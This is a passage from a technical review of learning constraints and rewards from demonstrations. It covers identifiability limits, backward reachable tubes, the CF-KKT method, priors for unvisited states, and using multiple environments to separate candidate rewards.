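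The third and fourth demonstrations each divide both counts by exactly four. Clearing two more cells accounts for all of this reduction, so the evidence about which of the other cells are forbidden comes entirely from the first two demonstrations.

Six of the eight unvisited cells are unsafe in all three remaining sets. The sets differ only on the other two cells: one bans the first, one bans the second and one bans both. No task on the grid has a better path that passes through just one of these two cells, so demonstrations can show that at least one of them is unsafe, but not which one or whether both are.

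One of the three sets forbids every cell the demonstrator didn't visit. Such a set always fits the demonstrations, because a visit is the only evidence that a cell is safe. It happens to be the true set on this grid, but a similar conclusion was wrong on the grid used by Shah and colleagues.

The method also depends on how close the demonstrator is to optimal. When people drove a car in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the cost of the driver's path. Between 90 and 100 per cent, they lowered the probability that the path was forbidden steadily from one to zero.

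### How far into a forbidden region evidence can reach

Even unlimited demonstrations of this kind cannot always reveal a whole forbidden region. Chou and colleagues prove that if the system moves at most Δx in one time step, the observer can be certain that a state is forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the region's edge.

To be certain that a particular state on a path that scores better than the demonstration is forbidden, the observer must know that every other state on that path is safe, including the one just before it. The system moves from that safe state to the forbidden one in a single step, so the forbidden state can be no more than Δx inside the forbidden region, which proves the claim.

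If the demonstrator moves up to 1 metre per step, the shell of a round pond with a radius of 10 metres covers at most 19 per cent of the pond. With steps of 10 centimetres, it covers at most 2 per cent. In continuous time, the demonstrator cannot jump across the edge, so any path into the pond passes through a continuous run of unknown states, and the shell shrinks to the edge itself.

A demonstrator who is forbidden to cross the edge of an area cannot reach the middle, so the demonstrations cannot show whether the middle is forbidden too. For example, the observer cannot tell a pond from a moat around an island where the demonstrator would be free to stand. The difference does not matter when planning a trip from outside, but it would matter to a robot that starts on the island.

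The observer may not learn even the whole shell. When the cost is path length, every shortcut that enters the region across a long straight edge passes through more than one of its states, so the observer can't tell which of them the demonstrator was avoiding. The system's dynamics can also limit the alternatives available to the demonstrator. If only one sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal in the time available, the observer can't infer from that choice what the demonstrator avoids.

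We can infer more about the unsafe region's interior if we assume its shape. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, describe the region by a few parameters, such as the sides of a box. If two opposite corners are unsafe and the region is a single box, everything between them must be unsafe too, even though no path went there. Their program can classify any state as certainly safe, certainly unsafe or undecided, but the certainty depends on the assumed shape being right. If the region might consist of several boxes, demonstrations can show that at least two are needed but never that there are only two, because a third might lie where it didn't affect any demonstration.

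A constraint on a feature similarly lets evidence from one place apply elsewhere. In the 2018 paper, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip on slopes of 0.05 or more. The program had the slope at every point and treated the ban as depending only on slope, so evidence that a slope was too steep in one place ruled it out everywhere. One demonstration was enough to recover the limit exactly, on a scale with steps of 0.005.

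### States where failure has become inevitable

The shell theorem concerns states deep inside the forbidden region, but a similar ambiguity affects states outside it. A car 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second has not hit anything, but no driver can stop it in time. Safe demonstrations never include this state, just as they never include a collision.

The *failure set* contains the states where the demonstrator has already failed. The *backward reachable tube* contains these states and all those from which the demonstrator cannot avoid failing if disturbances such as wind are as bad as they can be. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that demonstrations cannot separate the states where the demonstrator has failed from those where failure is inevitable. They compare two demonstrators who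 maximise the same objective, one while avoiding the failure set and the other while avoiding the whole tube.

Their proof shows that a demonstrator who avoids the failure set and one who avoids the tube have the same permitted policies, and therefore the same best ones. Anyone who enters the tube will fail sooner or later, so a policy that never fails never enters the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube never fails. The same argument applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies within the tube, so all of these sets fit the demonstrations equally well.

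Which of these sets a program returns depends on how it learns. Qadri and colleagues analyse a method that first trains a learner with no constraint and then compares the states it visits with those the expert visits. An ideal classifier scores each state by

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The unconstrained learner is soft-optimal and visits every state with some probability. The expert never visits the tube, so the score there is infinite. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, all other scores are finite, and the program returns exactly the tube.

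That last condition ensures that the expert never leaves a place unvisited merely because it had no reason to go there. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee in practice, so they use demonstrations of many tasks to cover more of the state space. In their experiment, a simulated car drove between about 200 pairs of starting points and goals around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. An agile version could change its speed and heading by up to 1.5 units, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. They computed each car's true tube numerically and found that the sluggish car's was larger. The constraints learned from each car's demonstrations were similar to that car's tube. They attribute the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations rarely covered.

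The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle, because the car could turn away at the last moment. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers often used agile systems like this, and that this made their programs appear to recover the failure set.

The difference matters when somebody applies the learned constraint to another machine. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and a lorry that brakes at 4 needs 50. An observer might learn from the lorry's demonstrations never to be within 50 metres of a wall at that speed, which would make the car brake twice as early as necessary. A constraint learned from the car is too loose for the lorry. A lorry moving at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall, is outside the car's tube but will certainly crash. The lorry can use the car's constraint safely only if it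 plans far enough ahead to avoid being forced into the car's tube later.

If the lorry does plan ahead, using the car's constraint rules out none of its safe policies. Qadri and colleagues assume that the less agile system has the larger tube, so any policy that keeps the lorry out of its own tube also keeps it out of the car's. They say that a constraint learned from a moderately agile system would make a less agile one overcautious, but this does not follow from their assumptions.

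Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several machines and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. This would remove states where failure is inevitable for the lorry but not for the car.

### When a penalty looks like a ban

All these inferences assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward or cost function. Without it, the observer can't tell whether a declined path had a lower cost, so a detour is no longer evidence of a ban. An angler who stands 3 metres from the bank might be obeying a limit or might like the water at that depth. Even an observer who knows that the angler wants to be near the fish at 5 metres can't distinguish a ban from a dislike of going further out. If that dislike adds a cost of 4 for each metre from the bank, the total cost is (x − 5)² + 4x, which is also lowest at 3 metres.

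Moving the fish would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Fish at 5 m | Fish at 6 m | Fish at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban beyond 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 2 m |
| Penalty of 4 per metre | 3 m | 4 m | 0 m |
| Likes standing at 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |

If the true rule is a ban, a robot that learned the penalty instead would break the ban when the fish moved out to 6 metres and stay on the bank unnecessarily when they came in to 2 metres.

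The penalty of 4 is the multiplier from the KKT conditions. The same substitution works for many sequential tasks. Researchers often define a constraint as a limit on the expected total of some cost, and a ban is the special case in which forbidden states have a positive cost and the limit is zero. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that a policy that is optimal under such a limit is also optimal without it if each cost, times the right multiplier, is subtracted from the reward. An observer could therefore ignore the constraint and infer this modified reward by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But the right multiplier depends on the setting, so the modified reward may not work under different transition probabilities or constraints, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn.

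When the reward is known, a detour puts a lower limit on the penalty. If an optimal demonstrator goes two steps out of its way to avoid lava, crossing the lava must be at least as bad as two extra steps. A ten-step detour would raise this limit to ten. No finite detour can prove a ban, which would mean that the demonstrator refuses to cross however long the detour is. A soft-optimal demonstrator would occasionally cross despite any finite penalty, but the observer might wait thousands of trips to see it, as with the earlier penalty of 10 extra steps.

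Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove when learning a constraint reduces to learning a reward. They start from a method that knows the reward r and searches for both a cost c and a multiplier λ:

$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; \big[\, J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) \,\big]$$

Here J(π, r − λc) is the total that policy π earns when the reward is r − λc, and π_E is the expert's policy. For each cost c and multiplier λ, the method compares the expert with the best possible policy. The expert can't do better than that policy, and if it does equally well, the cost and multiplier explain its behaviour.

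The cost and the multiplier appear only as a product, so a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 4 is the same as a cost of 4 with a multiplier of 1. If the program may scale its costs by any non-negative number, it can therefore leave out the multiplier and search for the cost alone. If the rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, and the set of policies is suitably closed and bounded, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves the problem. The program learns a total reward that explains the expert, then subtracts it from the known reward to get the cost.

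This argument fails if the program may only label each state forbidden (cost 1) or permitted (cost 0), because then it can't scale the cost. Hugessen and colleagues give up this strict division to simplify the calculation. In their tests on simulated robots, the simpler method matched or outperformed earlier constraint-learning methods. They also keep the learned cost positive and push it towards zero in states the expert visited, so that it can only discourage the robot from going where the expert did not.

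Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare learning a constraint with learning a correction to a known reward. The correction needs fewer samples but may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment, whereas transferring the constraint largely avoids this problem. In the angler example, a correction of 4 per metre reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly but stops enforcing the limit as soon as the fish move further out.

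An observer can learn something about what is allowed without knowing the reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety in this case, and offer a method that can. Suppose one safe policy makes 10 units of noise per trip and uses 2 of fuel, and another makes 4 of noise and uses 8 of fuel. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of 7 units of noise and 5 of fuel. If the unknown constraints are limits on weighted sums of these averages, this mixture must also be safe, because each of its sums lies between those of the two safe policies. The method therefore allows a new policy if its averages match those of some mixture of the demonstrated policies. It does not need to explain why the demonstrators behaved as they did, but it cannot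 show that anything outside the mixtures is forbidden. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a mixture that is safe on average could still exceed a limit on a particular trip.

### Generating examples of what is forbidden

When the reward is known, the observer can use the opportunities the demonstrator declined as training data. Zhang and colleagues introduced a method for this, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), that does not require known dynamics, a known form for the constraint, or recordings of unsafe trajectories.

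The method first trains a neural network on only the safe demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, randomly alters the actions in 64 ways, and predicts the path each version would follow. If an altered version would have received a higher reward than the expert's actions, the method treats this as evidence that the predicted path violates a constraint. It trains a second network, which represents the constraint, to give the states on that path high scores on average.

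Reward over 24 steps could be misleading, because the alteration might gain speed now and cause a fall at step 30. The comparison therefore adds an estimate of the reward the expert would go on to collect from the final state. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the predictions and the estimate of the best permitted future are exact, any altered path that beats a globally optimal expert must break the constraint within the stretch. Otherwise, the expert could have collected more reward by following the altered path and then continuing in the best permitted way, and so would not have been optimal.

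Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, a 2024 method that also learns from a fixed dataset. To learn the constraint, both methods used 50,000 expert transitions for each of five simulated robots, and ICSDICE alone also used 200,000 transitions from policies that might break the constraint. They then used both datasets to train a policy under each learned constraint, and counted how many steps per 1,000 broke the true constraint.

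| Robot | What the hidden constraint limits | Selected paths that truly broke it | Violations with ICSDICE | Violations with CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 100% | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant with restricted joints | Joint speeds | 100% | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 92% | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 95% | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 100% | 170.1 | 74.3 |

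At least 92 per cent of the paths the method selected broke the true constraint somewhere (third column), which supports the idea behind the method. In three of the five tasks, however, the improved safety came with a lower reward than under ICSDICE.

These tasks suit the method because improving the reward tends to push the robot against the constraint. The ant and the walker get more reward by moving faster, which their hidden limits forbid. The effect is delayed for the half-cheetah: none of the selected paths broke its position limit at the first step, but 83 per cent were breaking it by the last. The method could not detect a limit that a higher reward would never lead the robot to break.

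The method also recovered the shape of forbidden regions in four simulated mazes. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap as the area shared by the inferred and true regions, divided by the area covered by either. Overlap averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For both methods, they marked the 15 per cent of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so the comparison tests where each method placed the constraint but not how well it could estimate the constraint's size.

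The KKT conditions can be enough to recover a constraint when its form is known and only one number is missing. Zhang and colleagues recovered a half-cheetah's position limit as −2.98 (the true value was −3) and the squared radius of an obstacle near a quadcopter as exactly 64, using a single demonstration of each task. For the ant, they estimated a limit of −2.05 instead of −3. They link this error to demonstrations that satisfied the optimality conditions less closely.

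When the constraint's form is unknown, the demonstrations and the KKT conditions give little information about which states off the demonstrated paths are safe. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the altered paths from CF-KKT and measuring how often the learned constraint scored a forbidden state higher than a permitted one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The learned constraint achieved between 38 and 52 per cent on four of the robots, and did well only on the half-cheetah, at 98 per cent.

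The altered paths had the opposite weakness. Used alone, they ranked states correctly 78 per cent of the time on average, but the resulting constraint rejected every transition in the test data, and the robots trained under it earned very little reward. The full method was slightly worse at ranking, at 75 per cent, but far better at setting the cutoff between allowed and forbidden. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes the same two dangers. A policy may avoid every state that no demonstrator visited, or it may enter those that appear to offer a high reward.

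CF-KKT thus relies on assumptions instead of unsafe recordings. It assumes that the expert is close to optimal, that the predictions remain accurate a short distance from the demonstrations, and that the observer knows the reward. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the last assumption by training a network to predict the reward, and violations by the half-cheetah rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Violations fell back to 51 when the researchers also trained the network to match the slope of the true reward, meaning how the reward changes with each state and action. This extra training requires the slope of the true reward, which an observer who did not know the reward would not have.

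## Choosing a prior when the evidence is silent

When several objectives fit the demonstrations equally well, a program that returns only one must choose it on other grounds. Sometimes it uses an explicit *prior*, which assigns a probability to each candidate before anyone sees a demonstration. More often, the choice comes from a tie-breaking rule, a penalty or the algorithm's starting values.

### How the usual rules break ties

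In the two-room example, an optimal demonstrator goes to the right room and stays there. This shows only that the right room's reward is at least as high as the left's. Ng and Russell's rule separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, so if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, it assigns −1 to the left room and 1 to the right. Ng and Russell also suggested subtracting a penalty for large rewards. A penalty of less than 2 per unit of reward leaves these values unchanged, while a penalty of more than 2 makes both zero. The apparent strength of the demonstrator's preference therefore comes entirely from the bound and the penalty.

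Maximum entropy selects a distribution over behaviour rather than a reward. Scobee and Sastry explain that Brian Ziebart's 2008 algorithm settles on a single policy, but that several rewards may lead to it. Suppose every trip takes ten steps, and the reward has one weight for each step in the left room and another for each step in the right. Raising both weights equally does not change the behaviour. The algorithm adjusts each weight according to the difference between the demonstrator's count of steps in that room and the count it currently predicts. Because every trip has ten steps in total, whatever the algorithm adds to one weight it subtracts from the other. If both weights start at 0, they will always sum to 0, and if both start at 5, they will always sum to 10. The starting values therefore act as a prior, though few people would call them one, because they determine the sum that the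 behaviour leaves open.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, makes the choice of prior explicit by multiplying each reward's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations. Suppose unlimited data show that the right room's reward is 2.44 higher than the left's. If the prior for each reward is the same bell curve centred on zero, the most probable rewards are −1.22 for the left room and 1.22 for the right. If the observer believes instead that rewards are never negative and usually small, the most probable rewards are 0 and 2.44. Both pairs predict the same behaviour in the original rooms, but they differ once a third room with a reward of 0 is available, because it is better than the left room under the first prior and no better under the second. With the bell-curve prior, the observer's uncertainty about the sum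 of the two rewards does not change, however much data comes from the original rooms.

A shortest-description prior favours the task that takes the fewest bits to write down, so the result depends on the language used to describe tasks. The encoding that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use counts only transitions between different nodes, so rules that ignore most events have short descriptions. A ban on lava needs extra transitions. If these take ten bits, their score favours the automaton without the ban by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, even on a grid with no lava. Preferring simpler descriptions also doesn't separate goals from mistakes when the observer doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is.

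For constraints in space, the observer can assume that neighbouring places are usually either all safe or all unsafe. The integer program that Chou and colleagues used in 2018 can include this assumption as a prior that penalises every pair of adjacent cells with different labels. Suppose the demonstrator walks around an area that could be either a pond or a moat with an island inside it. The moat has an inner edge as well as an outer one, so it incurs a larger penalty, and the observer infers a pond. That is a sensible guess in most parks, but the same prior would lead the observer to label an unvisited open manhole safe because the pavement around it is safe.

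### What to assume about unvisited states

For constraints, the most important choice is usually the default for states the demonstrator never visited. The angler who stood beside the fish, 5 metres out, would have stood there under any limit of 5 metres or more. An observer who adds as few bans as possible concludes that there is no limit, while one who treats everything unshown as unsafe sets the limit at 5 metres. A prior allows answers in between. If all limits from 0 to 10 metres seemed equally likely at first, there is now an 80 per cent chance that standing at 6 metres is allowed. With a prior from 0 to 20 metres, the chance is 93 per cent.

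*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses this kind of update. It discards every constraint that conflicts with the demonstrations and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This treats the demonstrations as equally likely under every remaining constraint, so those constraints keep their relative odds.

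In Scobee and Sastry's model, extra bans raise the likelihood as long as the demonstrator respects them. With a uniform prior and no limit on the candidates, the best answer is therefore always to forbid every combination of state and action that the demonstrations don't contain. Scobee and Sastry consider choosing from a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large ones, but the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Their algorithm adds one ban at a time, always the one that rules out the behaviour with the most total probability, until the improvement falls below a threshold. They prove that its first three bans rule out at least 70 per cent as much probability as the best possible three.

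A test of this algorithm used 16 volunteers, who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the empty floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its squares, and it banned three squares that were free. The missed squares hardly matter for walkers with the same start and goal, because the squares it did ban keep them away from the others. A robot that starts elsewhere could still hit the obstacle in a square the algorithm missed.

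A robot with a hundred continuous variables has too many states to test bans one state at a time. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to output a number near 1 for permitted behaviour and near 0 for forbidden behaviour. A penalty on outputs below 1 encourages the network to forbid as little as possible. The paper compares this method with two other classifiers on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which had to stay on one side of a line. The method and one of the other classifiers matched the expert.

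The difference appeared when Anwar and colleagues reused the learned constraints to train a robot that moves in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. Under either rival method's constraints, the new robots never crossed the line, but they earned less than robots trained without constraints, whose trips ended as soon as they crossed it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the rival methods had forbidden too much. One of those methods had matched the expert on the original task, so the problem had not shown up there. Their own method reached the expert's level on both new robots, but its penalty covers only states that the expert or the learner visits. In all other states, the default depends on how the network extrapolates.

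Even a method that looks for opportunities the demonstrator declined needs a preference of this kind. Inactive and active constraints both satisfy the KKT conditions, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the scores of demonstrated states towards zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe. The penalty favours constraints that the demonstrator came close to breaking.

Treating everything the demonstrations didn't show as unsafe never permits a violation, provided that the demonstrators obeyed the constraint and it stays the same, but it may leave the robot with nothing it can do. Chou and colleagues give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home. Unless the demonstrations reach the limits of every one of its many constraints, nobody can guarantee that a new path is safe. The region that is safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations can be tiny or split into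 separate pieces, with no path to the goal that is guaranteed to be safe. Chou and colleagues therefore allow paths through regions not known to be safe, as long as the probability of a violation stays low.

Shah and colleagues, whose program learned from travellers who preferred grass or rocks, measured such errors on a 5-by-5 grid. They compared their method with the neural method of Anwar and colleagues and with Scobee and Sastry's approach, which McPherson, Stocking and Sastry had extended to uncertain outcomes in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021). The mean squared error was 0.36 for the neural method, 0.25 for the extended approach and 0.027 for their own. If each tile is marked either safe or unsafe, these errors correspond to about nine, six and less than one wrong tile out of 25.

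The program may well do better because it learns the reward from the demonstrations, whereas the older methods take one as given. Grouping the travellers by preference does not explain the improvement, because the error was still 0.027 when the program fitted a single set of preferences to everyone. Over 50 runs, an average of 13 per cent of the bans it inferred were still false, and it missed 4.5 per cent of the forbidden tiles. False bans were most common with a single demonstration, which leaves most of the grid unvisited.

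### A prior that no demonstration can change

On the grid with no lava, the demonstrations have the same probability L whether or not the demonstrator is under a ban. An observer who starts 90 per cent sure of the ban ends with

$$P(\text{ban} \mid \text{demonstrations}) = \frac{0.9\,L}{0.9\,L + 0.1\,L} = 0.9$$

An observer who starts at 50 per cent likewise ends at 50 per cent. The table compares this result with those for the two grids that have lava, for a soft-optimal demonstrator with λ = 1 who never crosses the lava.

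| Environment | Prior 50%, after 3 trips | Prior 50%, after 1,000 trips | Prior 90%, after 3 trips | Prior 90%, after 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Lava on the long route | 50.2% | 92.2% | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Lava on the short route | 99.8% | over 99.99% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The two observers almost agree after three trips if there is lava on the short route, and move closer over a thousand trips if it is on the long route. If there is no lava, they never move closer. A program with a fixed default hides this disagreement because it returns a definite answer anyway. A program that adds as few bans as possible reports no ban on lava, while one that forbids everything unshown reports a ban. Each program would return the same answer if it had no recordings.

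### Where an informative prior can come from

The observer can base a prior on other tasks. Suppose the observer has studied ten demonstrators from the same company on grids where lava lay on the short route, and nine of them obeyed a ban. If the observer initially considered every possible share of ban-obeying employees equally likely, the probability that the next one obeys the ban is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 83 per cent. The observer can use this figure as the prior for the grid with no lava, but only if the new demonstrator works under the same rules as the others.

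People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places they use. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a household robot whose owner, Alice, sends it to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it. Suppose she would have a 1 per cent chance of breaking it each day if she didn't care about it, and would never break it if she did. If she didn't care, the vase would have only a 2.6 per cent chance of surviving a year, so finding it intact after a year favours care by 39 to 1. A vase in a locked cabinet would survive either way, so it gives no evidence of whether she cares.

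The program considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the room's present state. It looks for the reward that is most probable given this state and a bell-curve prior over the reward's weights. In grid simulations, the robot went round the vase. Unlike programs that only penalise changes to the room, it also inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more.

The program failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. It was told that Alice had started in the bottom left corner, from which no sensible path to her goal went near the vase. It therefore inferred almost no penalty for breaking the vase, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers withheld the starting point and made every start equally likely, the robot avoided the vase. Some of the possible routes now led past the vase, so the fact that it was intact counted as evidence that Alice cared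 about it. They describe the improvement as counterintuitive, and it was partly luck, because Alice had not gone near the vase and it would have survived even if she hadn't cared about it.

The assumed length of Alice's stay also affects the result. If the program overestimates it, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence of care, but two apples look like a poor harvest, which suggests that Alice doesn't much want them. Considering every possible past is feasible only in small grid worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) trained neural networks to simulate a person's actions backwards in time, and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single observed state.

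### Instructions and language models

An instruction can state a ban directly, as when Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues told their program in advance to avoid lava. Most instructions are less complete, and researchers have begun to use language models to fill the gaps with common sense.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A curved path might mean that the user wants the mug away from the laptop, close to the person or both. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" narrows this down. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. The researchers then train a reward network on the demonstrations and penalise it if random changes to an unmarked number alter the reward. The marks act as a prior that most of the scene doesn't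 matter. In simulation, a method that only gave the instruction to the network as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

They also tried ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away". A second language model, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same points and suggested what the user had left out. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. The next table shows how accurate the marks were.

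| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Marking an irrelevant number leaves some ambiguity, which further demonstrations may resolve. Failing to mark a relevant one is more serious, because it steers the network away from something the user cares about. Clearer instructions reduced the first error but not the second.

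A wrong mark does more harm the more strictly the program applies it. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the unmarked numbers, the language model's errors led to poor results, especially with many demonstrations. Deletion is like a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise. The penalty is a softer prior that enough demonstrations can outweigh. In a test with 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, the researchers measured how far the chosen path fell short of the best available one. Compared with the method that used the instruction only as an input, the penalty gave a shortfall 45 per cent smaller with GPT-4o's marks and 59 per cent smaller with perfect marks.

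The results for ambiguous instructions are somewhat better than they would be in practice. GPT-5 clarified the instructions in five separate rounds, and Hwang and colleagues trained the reward network on the most accurate round, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers. Newer language models would probably make fewer errors. But the experiments always included an instruction, so they don't measure how well a language model can guess a ban that nobody has mentioned.

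### Does a prior only move the problem?

A sceptic might object that a prior replaces one unanswerable question with another. The demonstrations on the grid with no lava cannot show whether the demonstrator is under a ban, and they cannot show whether the observer should have started at 90 per cent or at 50 either. The objection is right if the 90 per cent is only a hunch or a software default, because the conclusion then just repeats the observer's assumption.

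But a prior can also summarise evidence from elsewhere. Bayes' theorem gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, so starting at 83 per cent because of ten earlier demonstrators is the same as starting from ignorance and adding those ten to the data. A prior of this kind is side information that other people can check. They can recount the demonstrators, or find out whether the nine who avoided lava were following a rule that the tenth and the newcomer don't share. A language model's common-sense guesses are harder to check because nobody can list the evidence behind each one, but researchers can still measure how often they are right, as Hwang and colleagues did.

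Observers can show how much of a conclusion came from the demonstrations by reporting the likelihood ratio beside the final probability. If the ratio is 1, a 90 per cent probability of a ban came entirely from the prior. If it is 9, an observer who began at even odds would reach 90 per cent after seeing the demonstrations.

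## Collecting evidence that separates the candidates

If the demonstrations are equally likely under two objectives, the observer needs a different kind of evidence, such as the same demonstrator's behavior in a second environment. Each environment has a feasible set, which contains the objectives consistent with the behavior seen there. The true objective belongs to both sets, so the observer can discard any candidate that is missing from either. For example, a courier who crosses a lawn to a depot may value reaching the depot or enjoy walking on grass. If the far side of the lawn is fenced off, a courier who values the depot will go around, while one who enjoys grass will still walk on the lawn.

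A second environment helps only if it rules out a reward that the first one allows. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts, where every reward that fits the first grid also fits the second. An observer who has studied the first grid therefore learns nothing more from the second, although an observer who started with the second would still need the first to rule out more rewards.

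### Two discount factors or two sets of dynamics

Cao and colleagues prove that two settings can be enough to identify a reward up to a constant. Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator keeps the same reward and the same λ, but acts under two sets of transition probabilities, T₁ and T₂, or two discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. The formula for the fitting rewards applies in each setting, with a separate unknown value function. Both versions must give the same reward, so

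$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') + v_1(s) = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s') + v_2(s)$$

Each state-action pair gives one equation, and each state has two unknowns. A grid of 64 tiles with four moves from each therefore gives 256 equations in 128 unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the behaviour, so the equations cannot determine that constant. Cao and colleagues call the two settings *value-distinguishing* if the equations determine everything else.

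In the two-room example with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the demonstrator chooses each room half the time under both the flat reward and the lopsided reward. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, this stays true under the flat reward. Under the lopsided reward, choosing the right room earns 9 more immediately, while the left room is worth 10 more afterwards. After discounting, that later advantage is worth 9 at γ = 0.9 but only 5 at γ = 0.5, so the demonstrator chooses the right room 98.2 per cent of the time.

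An observer who doesn't know the reward can infer it from the two policies. Let d be how much more the left room is worth than the right at γ = 0.9, and e the same difference at γ = 0.5. In the left room, the first policy implies that the reward for moving exceeds the reward for staying by 0.9d, and the second implies that it does so by 4 + 0.5e. Staying in the left room and moving into it from the right are equally probable within each setting, so d = e. Substituting d for e gives 0.9d = 4 + 0.5d, so d = 10, and only the lopsided reward fits both policies, up to a constant.

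Changing the discount factor adds no information in the version where both doors of each room lead to the other room, because the demonstrator still can't choose between the rooms. Changing the dynamics would help. If one door in each room led back into the same room, the demonstrator could choose, and the two settings together would identify the reward, provided the observer assumes that the reward for using that door is itself unchanged.

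The two settings also need to differ enough for the observer to measure the difference. An error of 0.1 in the estimated log odds of going right changes the estimate of d by 0.25 if the second discount factor is 0.5, but by 10 if it is 0.89. An experimenter can lower a demonstrator's effective discount factor by ending the trial with a fixed probability at every step. A probability of about 44 per cent lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5.

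### A test for any number of settings

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a calculation. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the transition matrices for action a in the two settings. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

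where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. The rank counts the independent equations. There are 2n unknowns, and the one missing equation corresponds to the constant. With three settings, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank 3n − 1, and the pattern continues for more. None of this depends on the demonstrator's behaviour, so the observer can run the test before recording anything.

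If only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to a condition on how differently the actions move the demonstrator between states. Rolland and colleagues note that this is the same condition under which a single demonstrator identifies a state-only reward. Varying the discount factor therefore lets the observer drop the state-only assumption, but doesn't help in environments where that assumption would not have been enough to identify the reward.

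On 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the test gave a rank of 35 every time, which is the number required. On a grid of 100 tiles, the program recovered the reward up to a constant when moves went astray 40 per cent of the time in one setting and 20 per cent in the other. It also did so when the two settings differed only in the discount factor.

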